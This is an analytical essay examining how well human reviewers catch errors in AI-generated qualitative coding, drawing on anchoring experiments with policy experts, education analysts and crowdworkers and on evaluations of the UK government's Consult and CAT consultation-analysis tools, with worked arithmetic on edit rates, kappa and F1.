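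The wording of a short label is hard to separate from its content. When asked how their company promoted diversity, one engineer replied, "They don't. If they do, it's invisible to me." One coder labelled the reply "Perception on diversity, equity and inclusion" and the other labelled it "Not perceiving DEI initiatives". The second label is better phrased, but it also records what the engineer said, while the first gives only the topic. An evaluator who prefers the second label may be responding to its wording, its content or both.

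To test whether evaluators preferred the model's codes for their phrasing, an editor could rewrite the human codes in the model's style without changing their meaning, and new evaluators could make the same choice. If the preference disappeared, phrasing would probably explain it. The evaluators would also need to mark factual mistakes, because the better of two codes can still be wrong.

The risk of persuasion is clearer in another part of the study, in which the evaluators rated only the model's codes. On average, they scored the model's explanations for selecting passages highest, at 3.21 out of 4, and its balance between surface and deeper meanings lowest, at 2.59. They commented that strong justifications sometimes masked weak codes or relied on assumptions that the data did not support. These evaluators noticed the problem in at least some cases, but they were scoring each code against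 eight criteria, which is slower and more deliberate than ordinary review.

### Why edit rate is not detection rate

Software can easily record how many labels a reviewer changes, but this edit rate is a poor measure of how many mistakes the reviewer caught.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels corrected | 150 of 200 | 50 of 200 |
| Correct labels spoiled | 50 of 800 | 150 of 800 |
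| Edit rate | 20% | 20% |
| Detection rate | 75% | 25% |
| Errors after review | 100 | 300 |

Both reviewers leave 80% of the labels unchanged. Reviewer A halves the number of errors, while reviewer B increases it by half.

To see why, let *e* be the share of labels that are wrong before review, *d* the detection rate and *s* the share of correct labels that the reviewer spoils. If the reviewer properly corrects every error they notice, then

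edit rate = *e* × *d* + (1 − *e*) × *s*

error rate after review = *e* × (1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*) × *s*.

The first formula adds good and bad edits together, so many combinations of *d* and *s* produce the same edit rate. A team can separate *d* from *s* only if it knows which labels were wrong. Even then, the formulas leave out passages the model failed to label.

In Beck and colleagues' experiment, the edit rate changed while accuracy stayed about the same. Half the participants had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. Because of the extra work, they rejected fewer suggestions, so they missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared in the adjusted analysis. A manager who looked only at the number of edits would have thought that the extra step made the review worse.

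A very low edit rate is just as ambiguous, as with the themes that DeTAILS testers barely changed. Time spent on each label doesn't resolve the ambiguity either, because participants in Beck and colleagues' study took about 55 seconds per table whether they judged it correctly or not.

### When errors become rare

People tend to miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it seldom appears. This effect is best known from visual search. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found in 2005 that people searching images for a target missed it more often when few images contained one, which is a concern for airport baggage screening. Checking codes is a different task, but a reviewer who has approved 50 good labels in a row may well read the next one less carefully.

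The experiments on AI suggestions have not really tested how well people catch rare errors. Beck and colleagues made the first three suggestions either all correct or all wrong, and found that this made no meaningful difference to how people handled the next seven. That is evidence against a lasting first impression, at least after three examples. But four of those seven suggestions were wrong for every participant, so errors were never rare. Dratsch and colleagues used wrong suggestions for 12 of their last 40 mammograms, and the models in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments were wrong on 37% to 50% of the questions. If rarity has the same effect on coding as on visual search, studies like these will overstate the share of errors that reviewers catch when a model is wrong 2% of the time.

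A better model can still leave fewer errors than a worse one, even if reviewers catch a smaller share of them. If reviewers miss half of 20 errors, ten remain, but if they miss a quarter of 200, 50 remain. The greater danger is that reviewers could change correct labels to wrong ones, and there are now 980 correct labels instead of 800. If reviewer A caught half of the 20 errors but still changed correct labels to wrong ones at the same rate, they would introduce about 61 new errors and leave 71 in total, more than three times as many as the model made.

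In practice, a reviewer who rarely finds a mistake may become reluctant to change anything, and so wrongly change fewer correct labels too. But if the reviewer catches only ten errors, wrongly changing ten of the 980 correct labels, or about 1%, cancels the benefit. The reviewer would then have changed 20 labels, as many as were wrong at the start, and 20 errors would remain.

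## Experiments in which coders see a model's suggestions first

A reviewer who keeps nine out of ten of a model's labels might have chosen most of them without seeing the model's suggestions. Three experiments therefore compare coding with and without those suggestions. The coders were policy experts in one, education analysts in another and crowdworkers, who do short online tasks for pay, in the third. In all three, people who saw the suggestions agreed with the model far more than people who worked unaided.

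### Four policy experts

In *The LLM Effect*, Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024) asked four experts in international policy to analyse eight interviews, each about an hour long, with people who influence AI policy in India. GPT-4 supplied the suggestions, and the experts thought aloud as they worked.

In the first stage, four experts drew up lists of topics from four of the transcripts. Two of them received GPT-4's list of 22 topics and a transcript it had already labelled, while the other two received only a transcript. Each pair then agreed on a joint list, with 12 topics for the assisted pair and 27 for the unassisted pair.

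Much of this gap appeared when the pairs merged their lists. Working individually, the assisted experts had found 14 and 12 topics, and the unaided experts 14 and 21. The unaided pair kept all 27 of their distinct topics (eight were on both lists), but the assisted pair cut theirs to 12. The experts also worked on their own assigned transcripts, so differences between the interviews may explain part of the gap. It is more telling that the assisted experts mostly grouped or removed GPT-4's topics and rarely added new ones.

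All four experts then agreed on a final list of 20 topics. GPT-4 had missed five of them entirely: civil society advocacy, transportation, policy institutions, policing and surveillance, and academia. Most of these were rare, but civil society advocacy had a coverage of 16% in the first set of transcripts. Policing and surveillance had only 6%, but the experts insisted on keeping it. The count of five probably understates what GPT-4 missed, because two of the four experts had worked from its suggestions.

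In the second stage, the experts applied the 20 topics to four new transcripts, which averaged 44 paragraphs. Each expert coded one transcript unaided and checked and corrected GPT-4's labels on another. Their individual results can be calculated from the published tables.

| Expert | Kappa with GPT-4, unaided | Kappa with GPT-4, assisted | Words per minute, unaided | Words per minute, assisted |
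|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 110 | 130 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.71 | 92 | 215 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 87 | 330 |
| 4 | 0.29 | 0.84 | 251 | 208 |
| Average | 0.44 | 0.72 | 135 | 221 |

Choi and colleagues report that coders averaged 96 words a minute without suggestions and 225 with them, an increase of 133%. They reasonably left out Expert 4, who kept being interrupted. But Expert 4 was also the only one who worked more slowly with suggestions, and including all four coders would reduce the increase to 64%. The published average is based on three people, one of whom sped up by 18% while another became almost four times as fast.

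The rise in kappa is more consistent. Experts 1 and 2 worked unaided first, and Experts 3 and 4 worked with suggestions first. Average kappa was 0.43 unaided and 0.70 with suggestions in the first pair, and 0.44 unaided and 0.73 with suggestions in the second, so practice or tiredness is unlikely to explain the difference.

The statistical test makes the result look more certain than it is because it treats paragraphs as independent. It compares 176 paragraphs in each condition and gives a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁴. But an expert who readily accepts suggestions will do so in many paragraphs, so 44 paragraphs from one person contain much less information than one paragraph each from 44 people. The same kind of test on the four experts' differences in kappa gives a p-value of about 0.09. All four experts' codes moved closer to GPT-4's, but four people are too few to show how large the effect would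 be among policy experts in general.

### Six analysts and a warning

In *Costs and Benefits of AI-Enabled Topic Modeling in P-20 Research*, Akter, Hunter and colleagues (2025) adapted this design to plans in which Missouri principals set goals for their schools. They added a condition in which analysts saw a warning with the suggestions. The warning explained anchoring, the tendency to stay close to an answer seen beforehand, and said that the researchers had found evidence of it among people who received a model's suggestions. It also invited the analysts to delete or change labels and asked them to be "extra critical".

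In the first stage, six analysts, two in each condition, read the same 11 plans, so their topic lists are easier to compare than the policy experts' lists. The unaided pair agreed on 15 topics, the pair given suggestions without a warning on eight, and the warned pair on 11. GPT-4o-mini's own list had eight topics. Seven of the warned pair's 11 topics were also on the model's list, compared with three of the unwarned pair's eight and four of the unaided pair's 15. With only two people in each condition, one person's preferences could produce these differences, but there is no sign that the warned pair followed the model's suggestions less closely than the unwarned pair.

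The second stage used 12 new plans and a list of 13 topics that all six analysts had agreed on. The results come from five analysts, who each worked in all three conditions.

| | Unaided | Suggestions | Suggestions and warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the model | 55% | 73% | 71% |
| Kappa between analysts | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Words per minute | 74 | 71 | 90 |

The warning barely reduced agreement with the model. However, every analyst worked unaided first, then with suggestions, and then with suggestions and the warning. By the last condition, they had practised the task and grown used to relying on the suggestions, or to checking them. Practice may also explain why they worked fastest in that condition, even though the researchers had asked them to take more care. A warning before the first suggestion might work better. The warned pair in the first stage had one from the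 start, but two people are too few to show whether this helps.

The fixed order also makes the rise from 55% to 73% harder to interpret, because analysts who have learned the topic list may agree more with a model that applies it consistently. But that learning is less likely to explain the whole rise, because the policy experts' agreement with GPT-4 increased whichever condition came first.

Akter and colleagues also tested whether suggestions changed how often analysts assigned each topic. They found no significant change for any of the 13 topics and concluded that topic identification had remained stable. But their estimates are imprecise. Unaided analysts assigned "academic assessments" to about 20% of the text fields in the plans. With suggestions, the estimate was one percentage point higher, with a standard error of almost seven points, so the data are compatible with anything from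 a fall of 12 points to a rise of 14.

Individual labels could also change while the total stays the same. If an analyst follows the model by removing "attendance" from one plan and adding it to another, agreement with the model rises but the number of plans with that label doesn't change.

### Four hundred and ten crowdworkers

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, by Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, reports the largest of the three experiments. They registered their hypotheses in advance and used 200 excerpts from small-group conversations in New York about vaccination and community support during the COVID-19 pandemic. Crowdworkers chose from 20 labels, such as "getting back to normal" as a motive for vaccination. Five people coded each excerpt in each condition, and each person took part in only one condition, so the order of conditions could not affect the results.

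One group of crowdworkers worked unaided. Three others saw GPT-4's labels, one as a list of suggested tags, one as a list marked as coming from AI, and one as answers already highlighted on the screen. The researchers calculated the share of GPT-4's labels that the crowdworkers also applied.

| Crowdworkers who applied GPT-4's label | Unaided | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least three of five | 40% | 81–87% |
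| At least four of five | 24% | 56–65% |
| All five | 8% | 28–38% |

The display had its largest effect on the rate of unanimous decisions, which reached 38% when the labels were already highlighted. People rated the suggestions about equally helpful whether or not they knew AI had written them.

The majority figures exaggerate how far individuals moved. Suppose each of five people applies a doubtful label 45% of the time when unaided and 70% of the time after seeing it suggested. If they decide separately, a majority will apply the label 41% of the time without the suggestion and 84% with it, so a 25-point shift in each person becomes a 43-point shift in the majority. Majority voting removes errors that only one or two people make, but it does little to correct errors caused by a suggestion that all five have seen.

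The shift also made GPT-4 look much more accurate. Its F1 averaged 0.47 against the majority labels of unaided coders and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions. GPT-4's labels were the same in both calculations, so the entire gain came from changes in the human labels. When the researchers repeated this with Llama 3.1 70B, its score rose from 0.44 to 0.79.

The average conceals large differences between labels.

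| Label | Excerpts with the label, unaided majority | GPT-4's F1 against unaided majority | GPT-4's F1 against assisted majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion of post-pandemic future | 15 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Mistrust or scepticism of vaccines | 19 | 0.65 | 0.94 |
| Unmet community needs | 22 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Basing decisions on data | 4 | 0.36 | 0.81 |
| Health education and support | 13 | 0.20 | 0.76 |
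| Reflections on the conversation | 9 | 0.13 | 0.40 |

For the post-pandemic future, GPT-4 already matched the crowdworkers well, and its score did not change when they saw its suggestions. For reflections on the conversation, its score tripled but remained low. Crowdworkers therefore still disagreed with GPT-4 on some labels, either by rejecting its suggestions or by adding labels it had not suggested.

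A research team could easily produce the same inflation by accident if it has people review a model's labels and then tests the model against the reviewed labels. Replacing the people with a second model does not solve the problem. Llama scored 0.62 when tested against GPT-4's labels, higher than either model scored against the unaided crowd's labels. The two models may apply the labels in similar ways that differ from the crowd's.

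Suggestions could also change a study's findings. When coders worked unaided, a majority found "basing decisions on data" in four of the 200 excerpts, the fewest for any of the three personal motives for vaccination. When GPT-4's suggestions were listed beside the text, a majority found it in 19, level with "getting back to normal". A health department planning a campaign might conclude from the second count that it should publish more data. Before trusting that conclusion, it would need to know what the speakers in the 15 extra excerpts had said about data.

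The researchers acknowledge that crowdworkers may be unusually easy to influence, and that people who know the community might reject more suggestions. But the policy experts' and education analysts' codes also moved towards the model's, so the effect is not limited to crowdworkers. It is unclear how the groups compare, because each experiment measured agreement differently.

The crowdworkers and policy experts also saw suggestions from old models, GPT-4 versions from November 2023 and January 2024. A current model would probably agree more with unaided coders, so its suggestions could change fewer labels. The scores for the post-pandemic future label fit that expectation, but a single label is weak evidence.

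### Speed and confidence

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara had predicted that suggestions would make people faster. Unaided crowdworkers averaged 54 seconds per excerpt, while the groups with GPT-4's suggestions averaged 66 to 79. But the assisted groups also had to answer a question about how helpful and accurate the suggestions were for every excerpt, which could account for some or all of the added time. The experiment found no time saving, but it does not show that reviewing suggestions is slower than coding unaided.

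The education analysts saved no measurable time either. In their first stage, unaided analysts took about 384 seconds per plan, and those with suggestions were estimated to take less than two seconds less. Akter and colleagues suggest that comparing each suggestion with one's own judgement may take as much time as the suggestion saves. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* reports that users of SenseMate, a platform that suggests codes to beginners, spent more time coding when they had its suggestions.

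The policy experts are the exception. Their transcripts were much longer, and suggestions may save more time when the alternative is considering 20 topics for each paragraph of an hour-long interview. Suggestions may also encourage skimming. Expert 3 went through a transcript at 330 words a minute when they were meant to be checking the labels on every paragraph, which is very fast even for reading alone.

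The suggestions raised crowdworkers' confidence more clearly than their speed. In the New York experiment, workers who saw suggestions felt more confident in their answers and said they understood the task and the community's concerns better. In a second test, on conversations from Boston, assisted workers again reported more confidence and a better understanding of the community.

To check whether the New York workers' understanding had fallen, the researchers added excerpts with an easy answer that nearly everybody had given in an earlier trial. Workers failed 11.6% of these checks, with no significant difference between conditions. That is reassuring about basic attention, but easy excerpts are a poor test of how workers handle difficult passages, where a plausible wrong label is harder to spot. The higher confidence could reflect real learning or just the comfort of a second opinion on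 the screen.

### Why agreement between assisted coders can mislead

Research teams often have two people code the same passages and report their agreement as kappa. A high kappa suggests that the codebook is clear enough for different people to reach the same result, but only if the coders worked independently. If both saw the same model suggestions, they may agree because they followed the model.

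An extreme example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a model applies a code to half the passages, and two coders ignore the text completely. Each coder copies the model's label on an independently chosen 80% of passages and tosses a coin for the rest.

Both coders copy the model on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of passages, where they always agree. On the other 36%, at least one of them has tossed a coin, so they agree on half of those passages, or 18% of the total. Their overall agreement is therefore 82%. Chance agreement is 50%, so kappa is (0.82 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.64. That is higher than the 0.60 between the two master's students who coded the survey answers about dating. The coders would reach the same 0.64 even if all the model's labels were wrong.

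Real coders do read the text, and suggestions may increase their agreement by improving their coding. For example, a suggested label can remind both coders of a rule they had forgotten. Kappa would rise in that case, but it also rises when both coders copy the same mistake.

The direct evidence from trained analysts is thin, because the average kappa of 0.57 unaided and 0.71 with suggestions comes from only two pairs of education analysts. One pair's kappa rose from 0.48 to 0.72 with suggestions, and to 0.79 with the warning. The other's rose from 0.65 to 0.69, then fell to 0.59 with the warning. Perhaps the warning made that pair think more independently, or the last set of plans was harder for them. All five crowdworkers accepted far more of GPT-4's labels when they had seen them, which is stronger evidence.

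Hiding coders' work from one another does not make them independent if they share a model. *CollabCoder* (2024) presents a tool that first gives each coder a private workspace, so that colleagues' codes don't influence them. In that workspace, coders can ask GPT to suggest codes. Two coders who ask for suggestions on the same sentence could therefore bring similar codes to their discussion without seeing each other's work.

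An earlier tool, CoAIcoder, went further by training one shared model on a team's past coding. It used older AI methods, before large language models were common in such tools. According to *CollabCoder*, it aimed to help the team reach a shared understanding sooner. That can be useful while colleagues are still writing a codebook, but the resulting agreement is not evidence that people outside the team would apply the codebook the same way.

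### Movement towards the model and acceptance of errors

None of the three experiments had a set of answers known to be right, so none can show how many of the accepted suggestions were wrong. Of every 100 labels that GPT-4 suggested, majorities of unaided crowdworkers would apply about 40, and majorities of those who saw the suggestions would apply about 84. Even if the 40 are all correct and the 16 that assisted majorities still reject are all wrong, the other 44 could be labels that unaided crowdworkers overlooked or errors that assisted crowdworkers accepted.

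| | If 40 of the 44 are right | If all 44 are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels among the 100 | 80 | 40 |
| Wrong labels among the 100 | 20 | 60 |
| Wrong labels that assisted majorities accept | 4 | 44 |
| Wrong labels that they reject | 16 | 16 |
| Detection rate | 80% | 27% |

The overlap with GPT-4 is the same in both columns. In the first, people reject four out of five mistakes and recover many labels they would otherwise have missed, while in the second they accept nearly three-quarters of the mistakes. A researcher who saw only the rise from 40% to 84% could not tell which had happened.

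One reason to take the first column seriously is that agreement among unaided crowdworkers was only low to medium in an earlier trial. Another is that someone choosing among 20 labels may easily forget one that fits. For example, if a speaker mentioned infection rates when explaining her decision, "basing decisions on data" would be a reasonable label even if most unaided workers had missed it.

Comparing the results with labels from community workers might have helped. Before the experiment, these workers had written the New York codebook and applied it to quotations from the conversations. Their labels could also contain mistakes, but the workers knew what the codes were for. The published comparison instead uses the unaided crowd's labels as its standard, so it cannot show whether GPT-4's suggestions moved people towards the community workers' labels or away from them.

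In the policy study, only one unaided expert coded each transcript in the second stage, so we can't tell how much of the disagreement with GPT-4 came from the difficulty of applying 20 topics to a long conversation.

Choi and colleagues argue that the suggestions must have caused the higher agreement, since nothing else changed between conditions. The balanced design supports that conclusion, though it involved only four people. But concluding that the suggestions "biased" the experts, in the sense of leading them astray, also requires assuming that their unaided codes were better. Treating unaided coding as the truth in all three experiments requires the same assumption, which is plausible for policy experts but less so for crowdworkers new to a codebook.

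Omissions come closest to having a known correct answer, because the policy experts agreed after discussion that five topics missing from GPT-4's list belonged in the final one. The unaided pair had considered these topics important, and a team of only assisted experts might well have left them out. But the first stage did not test whether the assisted experts would have found the five topics without GPT-4's list, because nobody worked on the same transcript both with and without it.

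### Coders who kept their own codes

Some studies of coding tools follow individual decisions closely enough to show how people respond when they disagree with a model. In *LLMCode*, Oksanen, Lucero and Hämäläinen (2025) had 26 designers code texts by hand before seeing GPT-4o's coding. Nineteen were students on a game design research course. The other seven took part in longer sessions, where they saw the model's highlights and codes beside their own and tried to make the two sets more similar.

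One of the seven had coded a passage as "background info". GPT-4o left the passage uncoded, so she deleted her code. When she ran the model again, it labelled the passage "Participant Background", and she put her code back. She later said that the model had influenced her. The two changes cannot both have been improvements, because the second reversed the first. The example is therefore more informative than a rise in agreement, although it concerns one passage and one person.

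The task encouraged such changes. The designers were supposed to raise two scores that measured how closely GPT-4o's coding matched theirs, mainly by giving it better examples and instructions. But they could also edit their own codes, and changing a code to match the model's would also raise the scores. Oksanen and colleagues recognise that such edits change the human baseline while researchers are using it to judge the model.

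Another designer was reluctant to adopt GPT-4o's codes because she had already coded the text herself and wasn't sure what they would add. A third considered the model's new codes "surprise" and "story" for comments about a game and found them very close to her own "novelty" and "lore". The model's suggestion prompted her to define "lore" more carefully, as more about the facts of the game's world than about how events unfolded. All three designers had coded by hand first, so having their own codes did not guarantee that they would keep them.

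The policy experts who received GPT-4's topics initially questioned the broad labels, then grew more comfortable with them because many matched their own thinking. They still said that the labels needed refining by hand. Expert 3's agreement with GPT-4 hardly changed in the second stage. This expert already had the highest unaided kappa, 0.60, and may have found less to disagree with rather than resisted the suggestions.

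The gap between participants' reservations about the model and the changes they made to its output is widest in the DeTAILS study, where researchers used Gemini 2.5 Pro to analyse Reddit posts. One participant said that the AI sometimes seemed to be managing users' expectations and producing false positives. Another preferred to do the initial coding himself and let the AI add to it later. A third said that in a real study she would probably spend a week checking the output. Yet every participant's final themes matched the model's exactly, including those of the six participants with more than four years' experience of thematic analysis.

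Sharma and colleagues found no significant differences between novices and experts in how much of the model's output they kept, but with six people in each group, the study could have missed a substantial difference. It also had no group that coded without the model's help. The researcher who wanted a week had to learn the software during her short session, so her caution might have led her to make more corrections in a study of her own.

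## What government consultation tools show about review

UK officials now check model-coded text on a much larger scale than in any of these experiments. Departments often ask the public open questions about planned policies, and some consultations receive more than 100,000 responses. Two tools sort the answers into themes. The Incubator for AI, a government team, built Consult, and the Department for Transport built the Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) with the Alan Turing Institute, a research centre. Consult has supported 38 live consultations across ten departments, and the UK government's *Innovation and prototyping* sets out a plan to offer it to all central departments from 2027, subject to testing. The Incubator cannot currently take on new consultations, according to its *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*.

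Both teams have compared their tool's work with people's. What those comparisons show about review depends on whether the people saw the tool's answers before giving their own.

| Evaluation | Tool compared with people | People compared with each other | Did people see the tool's answers first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consult, Scotland | F1 0.76, 60% of responses unchanged | Not measured | Yes |
| Consult, Work and Pensions | F1 0.82, 73% unchanged | F1 0.71, 65% identical | Yes, in both comparisons |
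| Consult, Water Commission | F1 0.79 and 0.82 | F1 0.74 | Not established |
| CAT, blind test | F1 0.75 | Kappa 0.34 to 0.77, depending on the question | No |
| CAT, live pilots | F1 0.93 | Kappa 0.75 on one question | Yes |

### Where officials step in

With Consult, the policy team edits and signs off the proposed list of themes before the tool assigns themes to responses. In the evaluations, reviewers checked these assignments one response at a time. The screen showed the response and the list of themes, with tickboxes for changing Consult's choices.

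The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) describes a similar sequence. Google's Gemini models read the responses several times in shuffled batches, and a further step merges the themes they find. CAT also lists "golden insights", points that only a few people raised but that could matter for policy. Officials read a random sample of responses alongside the themes and insights, and can reword, merge, split, remove or add themes. Several models then read every response, and CAT assigns a theme when most of them agree.

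CAT's users must review the themes, but checking the assignments is optional. The department thinks officials' time is better spent on the themes and on interpreting the results for the final report.

Reading a random sample of responses is a better way to look for missing themes than the procedure used in Scotland. Officials there received a short list of themes, a longer list from an earlier step, and three example responses per theme, later ten. Responses chosen to illustrate the listed themes are unlikely to reveal a missing one.

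### What Scottish officials found after signing off the themes

The Scottish Government used Consult on a consultation about regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures. *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) describes how four officials revised the themes over several rounds, and six then split the responses between them to check which themes had been assigned. The reviewers left the assignments unchanged for 60% of responses. Like any edit rate, this figure doesn't show how many errors they caught.

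The officials did make many corrections, adding themes 1,671 times and removing them 763 times. Reviewers of the Work and Pensions consultation also added about three times as many themes as they removed. Omissions are usually hard to find, but here each answer was short and the full list of themes was beside it, so a reviewer could notice a missing theme without searching a long transcript. Adding a theme may also feel easier than removing one, since it doesn't require the reviewer to decide that the tool was wrong.

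Themes missing from the list were a bigger problem. Reviewers marked 14% of responses "Other", the label for reasons the list did not cover. They used it 793 times, while Consult had used it 47 times. The 14% probably overstates how much the list missed, because reviewers sometimes used "Other" for general negative comments or when they had overlooked a listed theme. But they also found new themes they considered important that several rounds of sign-off had missed.

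When the officials looked back at Consult's longer list, they often found the themes that were missing from the approved list. They concluded that they should have trusted Consult's original themes more and changed them less. They noticed the omissions only because they went on to read the responses individually. A department that approved the themes and skipped that step would probably have missed them.

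The median review took 23 seconds per response, and longer responses took more time. Responses that reviewers handled in 20 to 30 seconds averaged 48 words, a reasonable reading pace. But one question had 18 themes, and 23 seconds is not long to consider all of them. Reviewers also took longer over responses they changed, but this is weak evidence of careful checking because making the changes itself takes time.

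### Two reviewers who started from the same answer

The Department for Work and Pensions used Consult for its consultation on health and disability benefits. The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) covers 87,738 responses to 17 questions, which 125 reviewers checked in two phases. In the first phase, two people separately reviewed Consult's assignments for each of 17,000 responses. In the second, one person reviewed the assignments for each of the remaining 70,738.

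The two people in the first phase assigned identical themes to 65% of responses, and the single reviewers in the second phase left Consult's themes unchanged for 73%. The Incubator concludes that Consult's themes matched the reviewers' more closely than the reviewers' matched each other's. That is true of the final answers, but both reviewers had started from Consult's themes.

When two people edit the same text separately, each edited version will often be closer to the original than to the other. Suppose each reviewer changes Consult's themes for 27 of 100 responses, chosen independently, and they never make the same change. Each agrees with Consult on 73 responses, but they agree with each other on only about 53 (0.73 × 0.73). This would happen even if Consult had assigned its themes at random and the reviewers had changed them arbitrarily. To measure how well two people agree on the task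 itself, the department would have needed at least some pairs to code responses without seeing Consult's answers.

The two figures also come from different phases, and policy experts gave more feedback on the themes between them. Scores can change a lot between phases. For a campaign run through an outside website, Consult's first-phase F1 was about 0.46 against one set of reviewers and 0.42 against the other, slightly below the 0.48 between the reviewers. In the second phase, its F1 against a single reviewer rose to about 0.86. The Incubator suggests that Consult may surpass the usual agreement between people, but it bases this on a comparison of the second-phase 0.86 with the first-phase 0.48.

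Clearer themes, different responses, or reviewers less inclined to make changes could each explain part of the increase. The low scores in the first phase are evidence that officials don't accept whatever Consult gives them. If those reviewers followed the procedure of the main evaluation, they saw Consult's answers and still changed many of them.

After the consultation closed, reviewers checked another 3,400 responses, because Consult had generated the themes before all the responses were in. They left 73% unchanged, the same share as before. In this second phase, reviewers chose "None of the above" for 4.5% of responses, compared with 14% in Scotland, which suggests that this list of themes had fewer gaps.

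### The Water Commission's 83%

In October 2025, the government announced that Consult had sorted more than 50,000 responses to the Independent Water Commission's call for evidence in about two hours, for £240. The commission's review informed the decision to abolish Ofwat, the water regulator (Horton, 2025, *Government-built AI ‘Consult’ Saves Thousands of Staff Days*).

The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* reports that Consult agreed with at least one of two expert groups almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other only 55% of the time. Consult could match either group, but each group could match only the other. If Consult had agreed with each group 55% of the time, independently, it would have matched at least one of them about 80% of the time (1 − 0.45²), slightly below the reported figure.

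However, the chances can't be fully independent, because whenever the two groups give the same answer, Consult matches both or neither. This limits how often it can have matched each group. Suppose the groups agree on 55 of 100 responses and differ on 45, and Consult matches at least one of them on 83.

| | Consult matches every agreed answer | Consult matches as few agreed answers as possible |
|---|---|---|
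| Agreed answers matched, out of 55 | 55 | 38 |
| Disputed answers where it matches one group, out of 45 | 28 | 45 |
| Average agreement with a single group | 69% | 60.5% |

If all the percentages cover the same responses and agreement means identical themes, Consult agreed with each group about 61% to 69% of the time on average. That is still higher than 55%, but by much less than the published comparison suggests. Consult's F1 scores were also higher, at 0.79 and 0.82 against the two groups, compared with 0.74 between the groups.

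The strength of this result depends on whether the groups coded blind, without seeing Consult's answers. If they started from those answers, the shared starting point could explain Consult's lead, as in the benefits consultation. Neither the government's announcement nor the Commission's account of its method makes clear whether they did. The Department for Transport notes that reviewers in this evaluation added new themes to around 12% of responses. They may have been editing Consult's output, but people coding blind could also have recorded themes that were missing from the list.

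Experts spent 22 hours checking Consult's results. At Scotland's median of 23 seconds per response, they could have reviewed about 3,400 responses in that time, so they can't have checked all 50,000 in the same way. The responses were also less varied than their number suggests. According to figures from the Independent Water Commission (2025), 48,345 of the 50,114 responses came through campaigns, including 970 that followed one template. Policy experts individually read the longest and most complicated submissions, which came from water companies, regulators and other organisations.

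### CAT with and without sight of its answers

The Department for Transport ran a blind test of CAT, in which people found and assigned themes without seeing the tool's output. In the live pilots, people started from that output and changed what they disagreed with.

| | Blind test | Live pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people's themes that CAT found (recall) | 75% | 90% |
| Share of CAT's themes that matched people's (precision) | 50% | 91% |
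| F1 for assigning themes to responses | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Kappa for assigning themes to responses | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| Questions used to test the themes | 11 | 32 |
| Questions used to test the assignments | 11 | 7 |

The largest difference is in precision. Half of CAT's themes had no match in the lists people made on their own, but reviewers who saw CAT's themes kept about nine in ten. Some of the unmatched themes may have been good ones that the first group overlooked or considered minor. Reviewers may also have kept themes they would not have thought worth listing themselves. The New York crowdworkers' results had the same ambiguity, since nobody knew which of the suggestions they accepted were right.

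The two tests differ in more than whether reviewers saw CAT's answers. For eight of the 11 blind questions, crowdworkers had written the responses and helped to code them. The live pilots used real consultations, and the reviewers knew the policy area. In the blind test, a language model decided which themes matched, with an F1 of about 0.8 on labelled examples, so some of CAT's apparent failures may be matching errors. In the live pilots, the team calculated CAT's score directly from the reviewers' changes. It counted a theme as wrong even if a reviewer changed only its title, which would have lowered the score.

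The assignment tests also differed in who wrote the themes. CAT applied themes written by people in the blind test, but in the live pilots it mostly applied its own, after officials had revised them. Its own themes may have been easier for it to use. The department also upgraded the models during the pilots, which probably helped on two of the four consultations.

The closest comparison is the Integrated National Transport Strategy, a call for ideas that appears in both tests. On its three blind questions, CAT found an average of 75% of the themes people identified (recall), and 60% of its own themes matched theirs (precision). On 19 questions in the live pilot, recall was 84% and precision was 89%. Recall rose less than in the full results, but precision still rose by almost 30 percentage points.

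The way the researchers prepared the blind questions hints at how much review itself can raise agreement. For one question, two researchers coded 50 responses separately and reached a kappa of 0.77. For two other questions, to save time, each researcher coded one alone and then reviewed 10% of the other's work. Their agreement score on those questions was 0.99, with no AI involved. These two questions may have been easier, and 10% was only about 20 responses per question, but people seem to change very little when they review a competent colleague's coding. That would help to explain the 0.91 in the live pilots.

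The department also reports that CAT generally agrees with people about as well as they agree with one another. Most of this evidence comes from crowdworkers, whose kappas with one another ranged from 0.34 to 0.54. CAT's kappas with them were slightly higher, at 0.37 to 0.56. On the question that two trained researchers coded separately, CAT's kappa with the human coding was 0.60, lower than the researchers' 0.77 with each other. CAT's kappa was higher than the human one on a survey of Kharkiv residents, at 0.92 against 0.75, but the reviewers there had started from CAT's answers.

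### Does review find nearly every main theme?

The department states that human review brings the chance of finding all the true main themes close to 100%. This assumes that officials who read enough randomly chosen responses will come across any main theme CAT has missed.

The team simulated 200,000 consultations with different numbers of responses and themes to estimate how many responses officials need to read. For each, it drew a random sample and recorded whether at least 95% of the themes appeared in it. It then built a calculator from the results. For a consultation with 5,000 responses and 15 themes, each present in at least 5% of responses, the calculator's recommended sample is 120 responses. Officials should keep reading if they are still finding new themes after that.

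The sampling step is likely to capture uncommon themes. A theme present in 5% of responses has a 0.2% chance (0.95¹²⁰) of being absent from a random sample of 120. Even if all 15 themes were that rare, there would be about a 97% chance of every one appearing.

But a theme can appear in the sample without the reader recognising it. Suppose CAT has missed four of the 15 themes, and the reader has an 80% chance of recognising each one when it appears. The chance of finding all four is 0.8⁴, or 41%. With CAT's list at hand, the reader may also file an unfamiliar point under an existing theme, for example by putting a worry about the cost of equipment under "practical barriers". Reading more responses helps if the reader sometimes notices the theme, but much less if the reader always files it under the same wrong heading.

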